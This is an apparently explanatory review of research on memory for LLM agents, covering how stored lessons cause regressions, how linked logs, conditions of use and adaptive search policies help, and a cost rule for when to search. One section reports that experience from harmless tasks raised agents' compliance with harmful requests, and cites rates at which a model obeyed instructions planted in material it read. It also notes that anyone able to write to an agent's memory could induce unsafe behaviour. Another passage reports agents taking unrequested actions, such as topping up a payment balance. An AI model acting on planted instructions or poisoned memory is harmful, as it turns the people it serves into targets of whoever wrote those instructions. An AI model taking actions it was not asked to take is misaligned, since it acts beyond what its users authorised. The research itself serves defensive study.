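| WikiTrace's lessons, unlinked | 87.0 | 98 | 39 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 113 | 26 |

ExpeL's memory changed the outcome of about 126 tasks, but it helped and hurt in nearly equal numbers, so its average is only 0.8 points above that of the agent without memory. On crafting tasks with new items, it lowered the success rate from 56.3% to 51.0%.

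WikiTrace scored highest in every suite and was the only memory that never scored below the agent without memory. Its regression averaged 4.5% across the suites, compared with 6.5% for the same lessons unlinked. More than half of its improvement over no memory came from the two crafting suites, where it added 21 and 25 points. In customer service it added 1.4 points, well within the variation between trials. When three of the suites were repeated with another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, WikiTrace scored 92.7, the unlinked lessons 90.9 and the agent without memory 71.2, so the links themselves added less there.

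### What caused the failures

Lee and colleagues then collected all 355 cases in which an agent had completed a task in all three runs without memory but failed it with memory. Of these, 46 came from WikiTrace itself. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful run of the same task and found the first turn where they diverged. It could attribute the failure to memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to a record, or if its actions followed a record's steps and departed from the successful run.

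It traced 184 of the failures, or 52%, to a record the agent had followed.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The record was wrong | 70 | A rule about desk lamps misstated when the task ends |
| A sound record did not cover this task | 41 | A contact wanted an Amazon order and a payment request. A record about answering text messages led the agent to send him a text too, which nobody had asked for |
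| The agent misread a sound record | 45 | A shop allowed one change to the items in an order. The agent inferred that it could change the address repeatedly |
| The agent passed over a better record | 28 | The agent followed a tip on searching contacts, ignored one on reading every page of results, and found five of six friends |
| No link to memory | 171 | The agent topped up a payment balance without being asked |

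The causes of failure depended on how the memory stored experience. Wrong records accounted for 31 of the 49 failures linked to ExpeL's rules, but only 2 of the 32 linked to Agent Workflow Memory, which keeps procedures that worked at least once. Agents more often failed because they misused those procedures or applied them to tasks they did not cover.

The 52% is a rough figure. One model made all the judgments, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it could judge only from the agent's written reasoning, which may not be what caused the failure. Many of the unlinked failures are probably due to chance. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all three reference runs, and will still fail one in ten later runs.

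Still, people have found much the same pattern by reading logs. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 coding tasks that an agent had completed in all three runs without memory. Manual inspection of the failures on these tasks under five memory systems found 115 in which memory had visibly shaped the decision or edit that caused the failure. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage. The least common error was persisting with a remembered edit despite conflicting evidence.

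### The lamp and the vase

One of ExpeL's failures came from a wrong rule about lamps. The agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. Under ExpeL's rule, such a task ends once the lamp is on and the object is at the lamp's location, either on the surface or in the agent's hand. But this game requires the agent to be holding the object. The agent switched on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and declared the task finished. Without memory, it had succeeded three times out of three.

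One of the successful runs behind the rule contradicts it. In that run, the lamp was on from turn 4 with a pencil beside it, but the game didn't end until the agent picked up the pencil at turn 8. The run was labeled only "success", so the model writing the rule had to infer which actions had mattered and got this wrong.

The agent with the vase also had its own evidence that the task was incomplete. The game stops by itself when a task is complete, and it was still running when the agent said it had finished. An agent with no rule to trust would have had more reason to try something else.

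### Linking a lesson to its source

ExpeL's agent had no way to check the rule. WikiTrace lets its agent check rules by storing experience in three layers. The top layer holds short lessons, at most three per run, each with a note of when it applies. Each lesson links to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and to the complete log.

The agent receives all the lessons at the start. It is told to open a lesson's source when the lesson lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed run or disagrees with another lesson, and whenever an action fails. It may take from an old run only facts that it can check against the present task, and it must never replay the run.

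In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. WikiTrace's agent opened the successful run, found that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links to the runs followed the warning and failed.

In 43% of the text-game runs where the agent opened a past run, doing so changed its plan. The links helped most when the agent opened a past run because of a problem or a doubt. WikiTrace then led the unlinked lessons by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when the agent was only being careful.

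Lee and colleagues attribute the lower regression to the links, but the two versions also differed in other ways. Only WikiTrace's agents were told to check doubtful lessons, and only they could see for every lesson whether its source had succeeded. Even when they opened no past runs, they beat the agents with unlinked lessons by 0.6 to 12.4 points and reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the instruction to check doubtful lessons, which would be much easier to add to an existing memory than a full archive of runs.

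Linking a lesson to its source log also cannot expose every bad lesson. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which the left and right controls are mirrored and the direction that works reverses between levels. All three runs with Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level. Checking the earlier level's log would have confirmed the old direction, because it had worked there.

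In two of the runs, the agent then rewrote the direction as a setting to supply each time. At the next reversal, it tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, the agent corrected the stored value, reused it after the next reversal, and was wrong again.

### Tasks that look alike

An agent is most likely to reuse a procedure when the new task resembles the old one. *STRATA* (2026) gives an extreme case from a set of science tasks about finding living things. A memory system called Hermes retrieved a detailed procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, and the agent followed it exactly. The agent scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on a task that it completed without memory. *STRATA* describes a trade-off between concrete procedures and abstract advice. An agent can execute a concrete procedure directly, which makes the procedure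 transfer well but also makes it dangerous, while abstract advice is safer but weaker.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, measured this temptation before the agent acted. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. They chose situations where a retrieved skill looked relevant but called for the wrong tool, and calculated

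margin = (top score among similar but wrong tools) − (top score among the right tool and making no call)

A positive margin means that the model prefers a wrong tool.

| What the model saw | Average margin |
|---|---|
| No memory | 7.31 |
| Skills taken only from past successes | 10.71 |
| The same, with irrelevant filler added | 6.60 |
| The same, with more procedural text added | 5.14 |
| The same, with conditions of use added | 2.26 |

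Two retrieved skills raised the margin by 3.4, which multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong tool by about 30. Adding conditions of use lowered the margin sharply, but about two-thirds of that reduction was unrelated to the conditions, because extra procedural text of the same length produced it too. The margin was still positive, at 2.26, so on average the model still favored the wrong tool, though much less strongly.

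Lin and colleagues add four fields to each skill, drawing on failed runs as well as successful ones. For the PHPUnit command used as an example throughout, they might read like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| When it applies | A quick check after a code edit |
| Warning sign | No test file carries the label ExternalServices any longer |
| What to avoid | Treating a pass as the final check before a release, since the command skips tests |
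| How to recover | If a test contacts an outside service, stop and look for the group's new name |

Software also checks each proposed call against these fields, can block or revise it, and gives a hint after a failed step. The next table lists success rates on AppWorld (168 everyday tasks in apps) and BFCL (800 function-calling tasks).

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Skills from successes | With "when it applies" only | Full system |
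|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 46.4% | 53.6% | 57.1% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 66.1% | 60.1% | 76.2% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-397B | 35.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 54.8% |
| BFCL, Qwen3-8B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 35.3% | 38.9% |
| BFCL, Qwen3-14B | 39.9% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| BFCL, Qwen3-32B | 43.5% | 46.8% | 46.4% | 46.9% |
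| BFCL, Qwen3.5-397B | 52.0% | 53.4% | 51.6% | 53.8% |

The full system did best in every row, though often by very little. It beat plain skills by three tasks on each benchmark with the largest model. Lin and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 23.8% on AppWorld over other skill memories, but that figure matches Qwen3-14B's gain over no memory. The same model gained 10.7 points over plain skills.

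Skills drawn from successes lowered the overall success rate in only two cases, both with small models on BFCL. The harm is easier to see in BFCL tasks that omit information a tool needs. On those tasks, plain skills lowered the largest model's success rate from 44.5% to 40.0%, and the full system brought it back to 44.0%.

Telling the agent only when a skill applies was not enough, and in two rows of the results it did worse than an agent with no memory. On Qwen3-8B, putting all the fields in the prompt without the software's repair hints produced nearly the whole gain on BFCL but none of it on AppWorld. Lin and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning. A model that reasons before it chooses a tool might notice a mismatch by itself, but they did not test this.

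### Copying old mistakes

If an agent stores whatever it did last time and copies it next time, it can repeat a mistake in later sessions. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using long sequences of tasks and three agents: one that writes code to answer questions about health records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. They call this "experience-following", and it happens whether or not the old output was right.

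| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial correct examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model or the agent itself approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agents that stored everything ended with up to 24 times as many records as they began with and did worse on all three jobs, though the difference on network attacks was negligible. To find out whether errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's own path in each with the correct one. The agents then did better, and the improvement grew during the test for those that had stored every run or every run a language model approved.

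The best results depended on checking each run against a known answer, as a stand-in for a human reviewer, but few working agents have a known answer to check against. When the check was reliable, deleting records that had led to poor results helped further, raising the health-records agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a language model did the checking, deleting records this way cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because a poor judge also deletes good records.

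All these figures come from GPT-4o mini, and the baseline is an agent with a small fixed memory rather than no memory, so they do not measure regression as Lee and colleagues define it. But they suggest how much an agent could lose by storing answers without verifying them, as Ostico's rules allow.

### Harmless experience and unsafe actions

Lee and colleagues also cite evidence that experience from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let seven models build memory from ordinary web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. With a fixed memory of workflows, every model carried out a larger share of the harmful requests on all three safety tests.

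More text in the prompt might have caused this by itself. In a further experiment, with a memory that grew as the agent worked, Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of the same length. These are some of the results:

| Test and model | No memory | With harmless experience | With filler instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
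| Web, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| Web, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Household, GPT-4o | 21% | 28% | 23% |
| Household, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 37% | 27% |
| Household, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 32% | 25% |

The filler had little effect, so the content of the experience was responsible, and retrieving more of it made the effect worse. Zhao and colleagues explain that a store of completed tasks shows an agent how to proceed but contains no examples of holding back. A note on lighting a stove that is harmless when the agent is following a recipe can be dangerous when someone asks it to start a fire.

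Part of the increase in unsafe behavior reflects competence more than recklessness. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned unsafe on the household test and attributed 39% of them to experience that had corrected the format of its output. Without memory, those attempts had failed because of formatting errors.

Storing refusals as well limited the rise, but the agents then turned down more legitimate requests. The four fields in *When Not to Imitate* had a similar drawback on one model. On a test with malicious instructions planted in material the agents read, Qwen3-8B obeyed them 8.0% of the time without memory, 10.0% with skills from successes and 5.9% with the full system. However, it completed only 36% of its legitimate tasks with the full system, compared with 41% without memory. Anyone who can write to an agent's memory could deliberately cause unsafe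 behavior, so an agent should not treat a record as authorized just because it is in the store.

### When to depart from a record

An agent has good reason to set a record aside when the situation is new, the record's conditions do not hold, or present evidence contradicts it, but each of these cases is harder to recognize than it sounds.

It is rarely obvious to an agent that a situation is new, because a similarity search always returns a nearest match. The agent has to identify the goal the record was written for. A procedure written for a different goal can still supply useful facts, such as the format of a command or the location of a file, and WikiTrace's rule of taking only facts that the agent can check is a sensible way to use it. The agent should work out the order of the steps afresh.

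An agent can easily check a record's conditions of use when someone has written them down. If nobody has, it can look at the run or document the record came from, though that will not help with a belief that was true in that setting but is false in the current one. If neither the conditions nor the source is available, the agent can look briefly at the project before running a stored command. This takes little time and would reveal, for example, that a test group had a new name.

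Evidence that contradicts memory deserves the most weight when the agent can observe it directly, as with a game that keeps running or a control that moves a piece the wrong way. A customer's claim that the bank has already approved a credit deserves less weight because the agent hasn't observed the approval. If the agent can run a safe, reversible test, it should, as two of the Claude runs did with the mirrored controls.

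Evidence that can disprove a recorded description of the world cannot show that a person has changed their mind, so recorded decisions need different treatment, as in Ostico's rule about consulting the user. The stored instruction to skip the external tests still stands even if they happen to run without errors. An agent that doubts such an instruction should ask the user, and wait for an answer before doing anything that would be hard to reverse.

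## When a search is worth its cost

An agent can disregard a record only after it has searched, and every search takes time and adds text to the context window. A developer can require a search before every action, require one at fixed points, such as at the start of a session or before a command, or leave the decision to the agent.

### Three search policies

The time it takes to search before every action depends mainly on where the memory is stored. *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) reports a total of 1.7 milliseconds for 20 searches when the store runs inside the agent's own program, and 2.2 seconds when it is a cloud database 110 milliseconds away. Khan develops the store used in these tests. Turning each query into a vector over the network adds 200 to 400 milliseconds per search, but a small local embedding model removes nearly all of that delay. These figures assume that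 software runs the search. If the agent has to call a search tool itself, each search takes an extra model step, which adds about a second.

The tokens add up faster. OpenClaw's recall plugin adds up to 768 tokens of notes to one message. If software added that many before each of 20 actions, the context window would hold 15,360 tokens of notes by the end. The model rereads the window at every step, so it would process about 161,000 extra tokens over the whole run, though providers can bill repeated text at a tenth of the usual rate. The notes also take up some of the model's attention. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that extra memory may fill a gap at one decision but repeat the context or distract the agent at another. Even adding notes before every action can't help when the record is missing or wrong.

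Searching at fixed points uses far fewer resources, but the results can become irrelevant as the task progresses. *SLEA-RL* (2026) gives the example of a household task in which, by step 20, the room the agent is in and the objects around it have little to do with the original request.

Khan and Lipizzi tested how memory checks affect repeated work. Their agents handled 24 security alerts, six per turn, and half of the alerts were reworded duplicates of earlier ones. The agents could see only their last four exchanges, so they often forgot what they had already investigated. With no working memory check, they repeated an average of 7.2 of the 12 duplicate investigations. When software loaded the whole memory at the start of each turn, GPT-5 nano repeated an average of 0.6 and GPT-5 mini 0.4. When software checked the memory before each investigation, neither model repeated any.

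The difference between the last two policies came from one of the five sets of alerts and was not statistically significant. Memory loaded at the start of a turn can't reveal a duplicate that arises during the turn, so Khan and Lipizzi suggest as a rule of thumb that two searches are too far apart if a mistake can arise between them. Their store was also small enough to load in full, which favored the fixed-point policy.

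Letting the agent decide whether to search adds no tokens when it doesn't search, but agents with optional skills often failed to load the ones they needed. Optional tools can also add many tokens when agents do use them. In another of Khan and Lipizzi's tests, agents with tools for saving and recalling facts used 1.8 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without them, largely because each call made the model reread the conversation.

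### The cost rule

Let s be the probability that the agent succeeds without memory. Memory adds the gain on tasks the agent would fail and subtracts the regression on tasks it would complete:

change in success = (1 − s) × gain − s × regression

A search pays when

change in success × value of a success > cost of the search

The table uses invented values of 0.30 for gain and 0.05 for regression.

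| Success without memory | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.025 | +0.125 |
| 0.80 | 0.060 | 0.040 | +0.020 |
| 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.048 | −0.033 |

An already reliable agent has few failures for memory to fix and many successes that it can turn into failures. Over 1,000 tasks at a success rate of 0.95, a compulsory search would fix 15 failures and cause about 48 new ones. *UpliftMem* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to buy a waterproof backpack for under $60. It picks one for $49 without memory, but with memory it follows an old recommendation and buys one for $89.

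The change is zero when s equals gain / (gain + regression), which here is about 0.86. Below that point, whether a search is worthwhile depends on its price. The cheapest memory in MERIT added about $0.0002 per episode, so at s = 0.80 a search is worth its cost if a success is worth more than one cent. Mishra and Mishra call this threshold the break-even task value and found it was a fraction of a cent for every memory design they tested. Above 0.86, even a free search does harm, and the harm grows with the value of the task.

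In tests by Lee and colleagues, the break-even point was about 0.79 for ExpeL and 0.94 for WikiTrace, based on the numbers of tasks fixed and broken. ExpeL's gains and losses nearly offset each other because the agent usually completed 79% of the tasks without memory. Part of any measured gain or loss is chance variation between runs, so a developer should also compare overall success with and without memory.

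How much a search helps also depends on whether the memory holds anything the task needs. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents without memory to agents that always searched a store called G-Memory, using three models in three agent frameworks. Searching raised success on household tasks in all nine combinations of model and framework. On trivia questions, it lowered accuracy in six, raised it in two and left it unchanged in one.

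The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 show that this contrast has little to do with how reliable the agent was to begin with. Without memory, it completed about 64% of the household tasks and answered about 73% of the trivia questions. Memory raised its household score by 15 to 18 points but lowered its trivia score by 0 to 2 points, presumably because a record of one trivia question seldom helps with another. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 27B showed the same contrast, but their scores follow DeepSeek's so closely across every memory tested that they add little independent evidence.

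### Learning when to search

If the benefit varies this much, a better policy would be to search only when a search is likely to help. In adaptive retrieval, a model or the software around it learns or estimates when to look something up. The idea came from systems that retrieve documents to answer questions. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) contrasts IR-CoT, a 2023 method that retrieves at every step of the model's reasoning, with Self-RAG (Asai and colleagues, 2024), which decides when to retrieve and then critiques the passages it gets. For an agent's memory, deciding when to retrieve avoids needless searches, and critiquing the results can reduce regression because the agent may reject a record that doesn't fit.

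Cai and colleagues train an agent to decide when to search by comparing runs with and without a search. A search that does worse than no search is penalized as much as a helpful one is rewarded, and repeating a query adds a further penalty. The agent had a large lead on science tasks but a smaller one on household tasks, where it completed 71.3% in an average of 12.7 rounds, compared with 68.7% in 14.0 rounds for an agent that kept training during the test but stored no experience. The agents differ in more than when they search, so the lead can't be attributed to timing alone.

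MemCon, the system that Jiang and colleagues propose, puts a small controller in front of the memory and leaves the language model unchanged. The controller describes the situation with a few coarse features, such as the task type, the number of steps taken, how full the memory is and whether the agent has just repeated an action. It then chooses among nine options, including a shallow or deep search, a search with a different query, and no search. After each task, it raises or lowers the scores of the options it chose, depending on whether the agent succeeded and how quickly. At first it tries every option, and later it favors those with high scores. Choosing an option is a table lookup, so it requires no extra model call.

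Jiang and colleagues compared MemCon with other ways of controlling the same store, using GPT-4.1 mini. The row without memory comes from their main results.

| Search policy | Household tasks | Science tasks | General assistant tasks | Input tokens per household task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 43.3% | 28.0% | 20.6% | 44,000 |
| Always search, with fixed settings | 59.7% | 34.0% | 21.2% | 45,000 |
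| Adjust the number of results to the query | 62.7% | 35.0% | 21.8% | 47,000 |
| Search further when the model is uncertain | 64.2% | 36.0% | 21.8% | 52,000 |
| Let a language model decide | 63.4% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 58,000 |
| MemCon | 67.9% | 38.0% | 22.4% | 39,000 |

Every adaptive policy beat fixed searching on household and science tasks, but only MemCon also used fewer tokens. The policy that let a language model decide whether to search used the most tokens, because each decision takes a model call.

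MemCon scored 67.9% with two additions that supply plans and split up tasks. The controller alone scored 64.9%, or 87 of the 134 household tasks, one more than the policy based on uncertainty. On the general assistant tasks, all the methods in the table scored between 34 and 37 correct answers out of 165. Most of these scores come from single runs, so the evidence favors adaptive searching over fixed searching but doesn't show which adaptive method is best.

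MemCon's clearest saving was on trivia. With GPT-4.1 mini in one framework, always searching raised the input from 58 to 288 tokens per question and lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 66.5%. MemCon answered 71.5% correctly with an average of 58 tokens, so it seems to have learned to leave the memory out almost entirely.

Liang and colleagues make a slightly different decision. Their system, UpliftMem, always searches, then predicts whether the agent would do better with some of the results or with none. It learns this by running training tasks both ways and comparing the outcomes:

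uplift = expected result with these records − expected result with no records

On tests of when to use memory, agents running on Qwen3-4B made the right decision 41.7% of the time with each store's ordinary search and 66.5% of the time with UpliftMem. For Qwen3-8B, which is also a small model, the figures were 44.4% and 68.8%. UpliftMem acts after the search has run, so it saves attention and prevents regression but doesn't save search time. Training also takes a lot of compute, because the task must be run again to learn the value of an untried combination of records.

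### When the agent is confident and wrong

Doubt is an obvious trigger for a search, but an agent may feel no doubt when it is wrong. In the PHPUnit case, the plain test command is right in so many projects that the agent would see no reason to hesitate in the one where it is wrong.

The cost rule shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent would complete 80 of 100 tasks without memory, with the same invented gain and regression rates as before. Suppose also that neither rate depends on whether the agent has doubts.

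| When the agent searches | Searches | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every task | 100 | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| When in doubt, with doubts about 15 of the 20 failures and 10 of the 80 successes | 25 | 4.5 | 0.5 | +4.0 |
| When in doubt, with doubts about 2 of the 20 failures and 16 of the 80 successes | 18 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

An agent that searches its memory only when in doubt gets twice the benefit of one that always searches, with a quarter of the searches, as long as its doubt is well placed. If it doubts in the wrong places, it would be better off with no memory at all.

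Real agents seem to fall somewhere between the two. In three text-based games, Lee and colleagues found that WikiTrace's agent opened the old runs behind its lessons in 22% of its attempts at tasks that the agent without memory always completed, and in 44% of its attempts at tasks that the agent without memory never completed. Opening an old run also appeared to help more on the harder tasks. At those rates, the agent in the table would search 26 times for a net change of about +1.8, nearly the same as if it searched every time. Still, WikiTrace's agent opened no old runs in more than half of its attempts at the hardest tasks, even though it already had all the lessons in its context window.

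Relying on doubt to prompt a search works worse for the security alerts. The models recognized only about five of the 12 duplicates and classified the rest as new incidents, so they had no reason to check whether those alerts had appeared before.

### Triggers that depend on the action

Software can require a search based on the action the agent is about to take, without measuring the agent's confidence. For example, it can require a search before a refund, a deployment or a deletion and let the agent read files without one. Ostico's rule for project commands already works this way, and it lets the agent skip the search in some cases, such as when the user has typed out the command.

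A search is worth more before an action that is hard to undo. Suppose a search raises the chance of success by two percentage points. If a failed deployment costs $200 to repair, searching first is worth $4. If opening the wrong file wastes one cent, searching first is worth $0.0002, about what the search costs. Irreversible actions are rare in most sessions, so searching before each of them adds little to the total cost.

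But high stakes alone don't justify the search. At a success rate of 0.95, where the invented memory lowers success by about 0.03, the same search before the deployment loses more than $6 on average. Asking a person to confirm would be a better safeguard.

That calculation treats all failures as equally bad, but they may not be. Suppose a bad record only makes the agent stop and ask an unnecessary question, which costs $5, while a good record prevents a $200 mistake. The expected benefit is then 0.05 × 0.30 × $200 − 0.95 × 0.05 × $5, or about $2.76, even though the agent completes fewer tasks without help. So before an irreversible action, a developer should consider what the agent would do if the memory were wrong. If errors in the records only make the agent more cautious, the records are worth consulting at success rates that would otherwise be too low.

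Some triggers respond to events and don't depend on the agent's confidence. MemCon can search again when the agent repeats an action, and WikiTrace's agent has instructions to consult old runs when an action fails. These triggers suit work that the agent can retry, but they come too late for a deletion or a payment.

Khan and Lipizzi's check before each investigation is a small test of a trigger tied to one type of action. The software searched only when the model chose to investigate, which happened for about 19 of the 24 alerts. It caught every duplicate that the models had missed and blocked no new work. The matching was easy because the software compared short lines naming the machine and the type of alert, which were almost identical for true duplicates. The test shows that an action can serve as a reliable trigger. It doesn't address whether the trigger should depend on reversibility,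 because a repeated investigation wastes effort but does no lasting harm. Stettler and colleagues tested a guard on refunds, which have real consequences, but it checked for earlier steps in the procedure and did not require a memory search.

The alert test also shows that a time limit can disable such a trigger. The software allowed 100 milliseconds of searching per turn, then let the agent proceed unchecked. When each search took 110 milliseconds, no check ran, so the agents repeated 7.2 investigations. Even with 500 milliseconds per turn, GPT-5 nano repeated 1.6. A limit like that is reasonable for frequent, harmless actions, but before a deletion the software can wait half a second for the search to finish.
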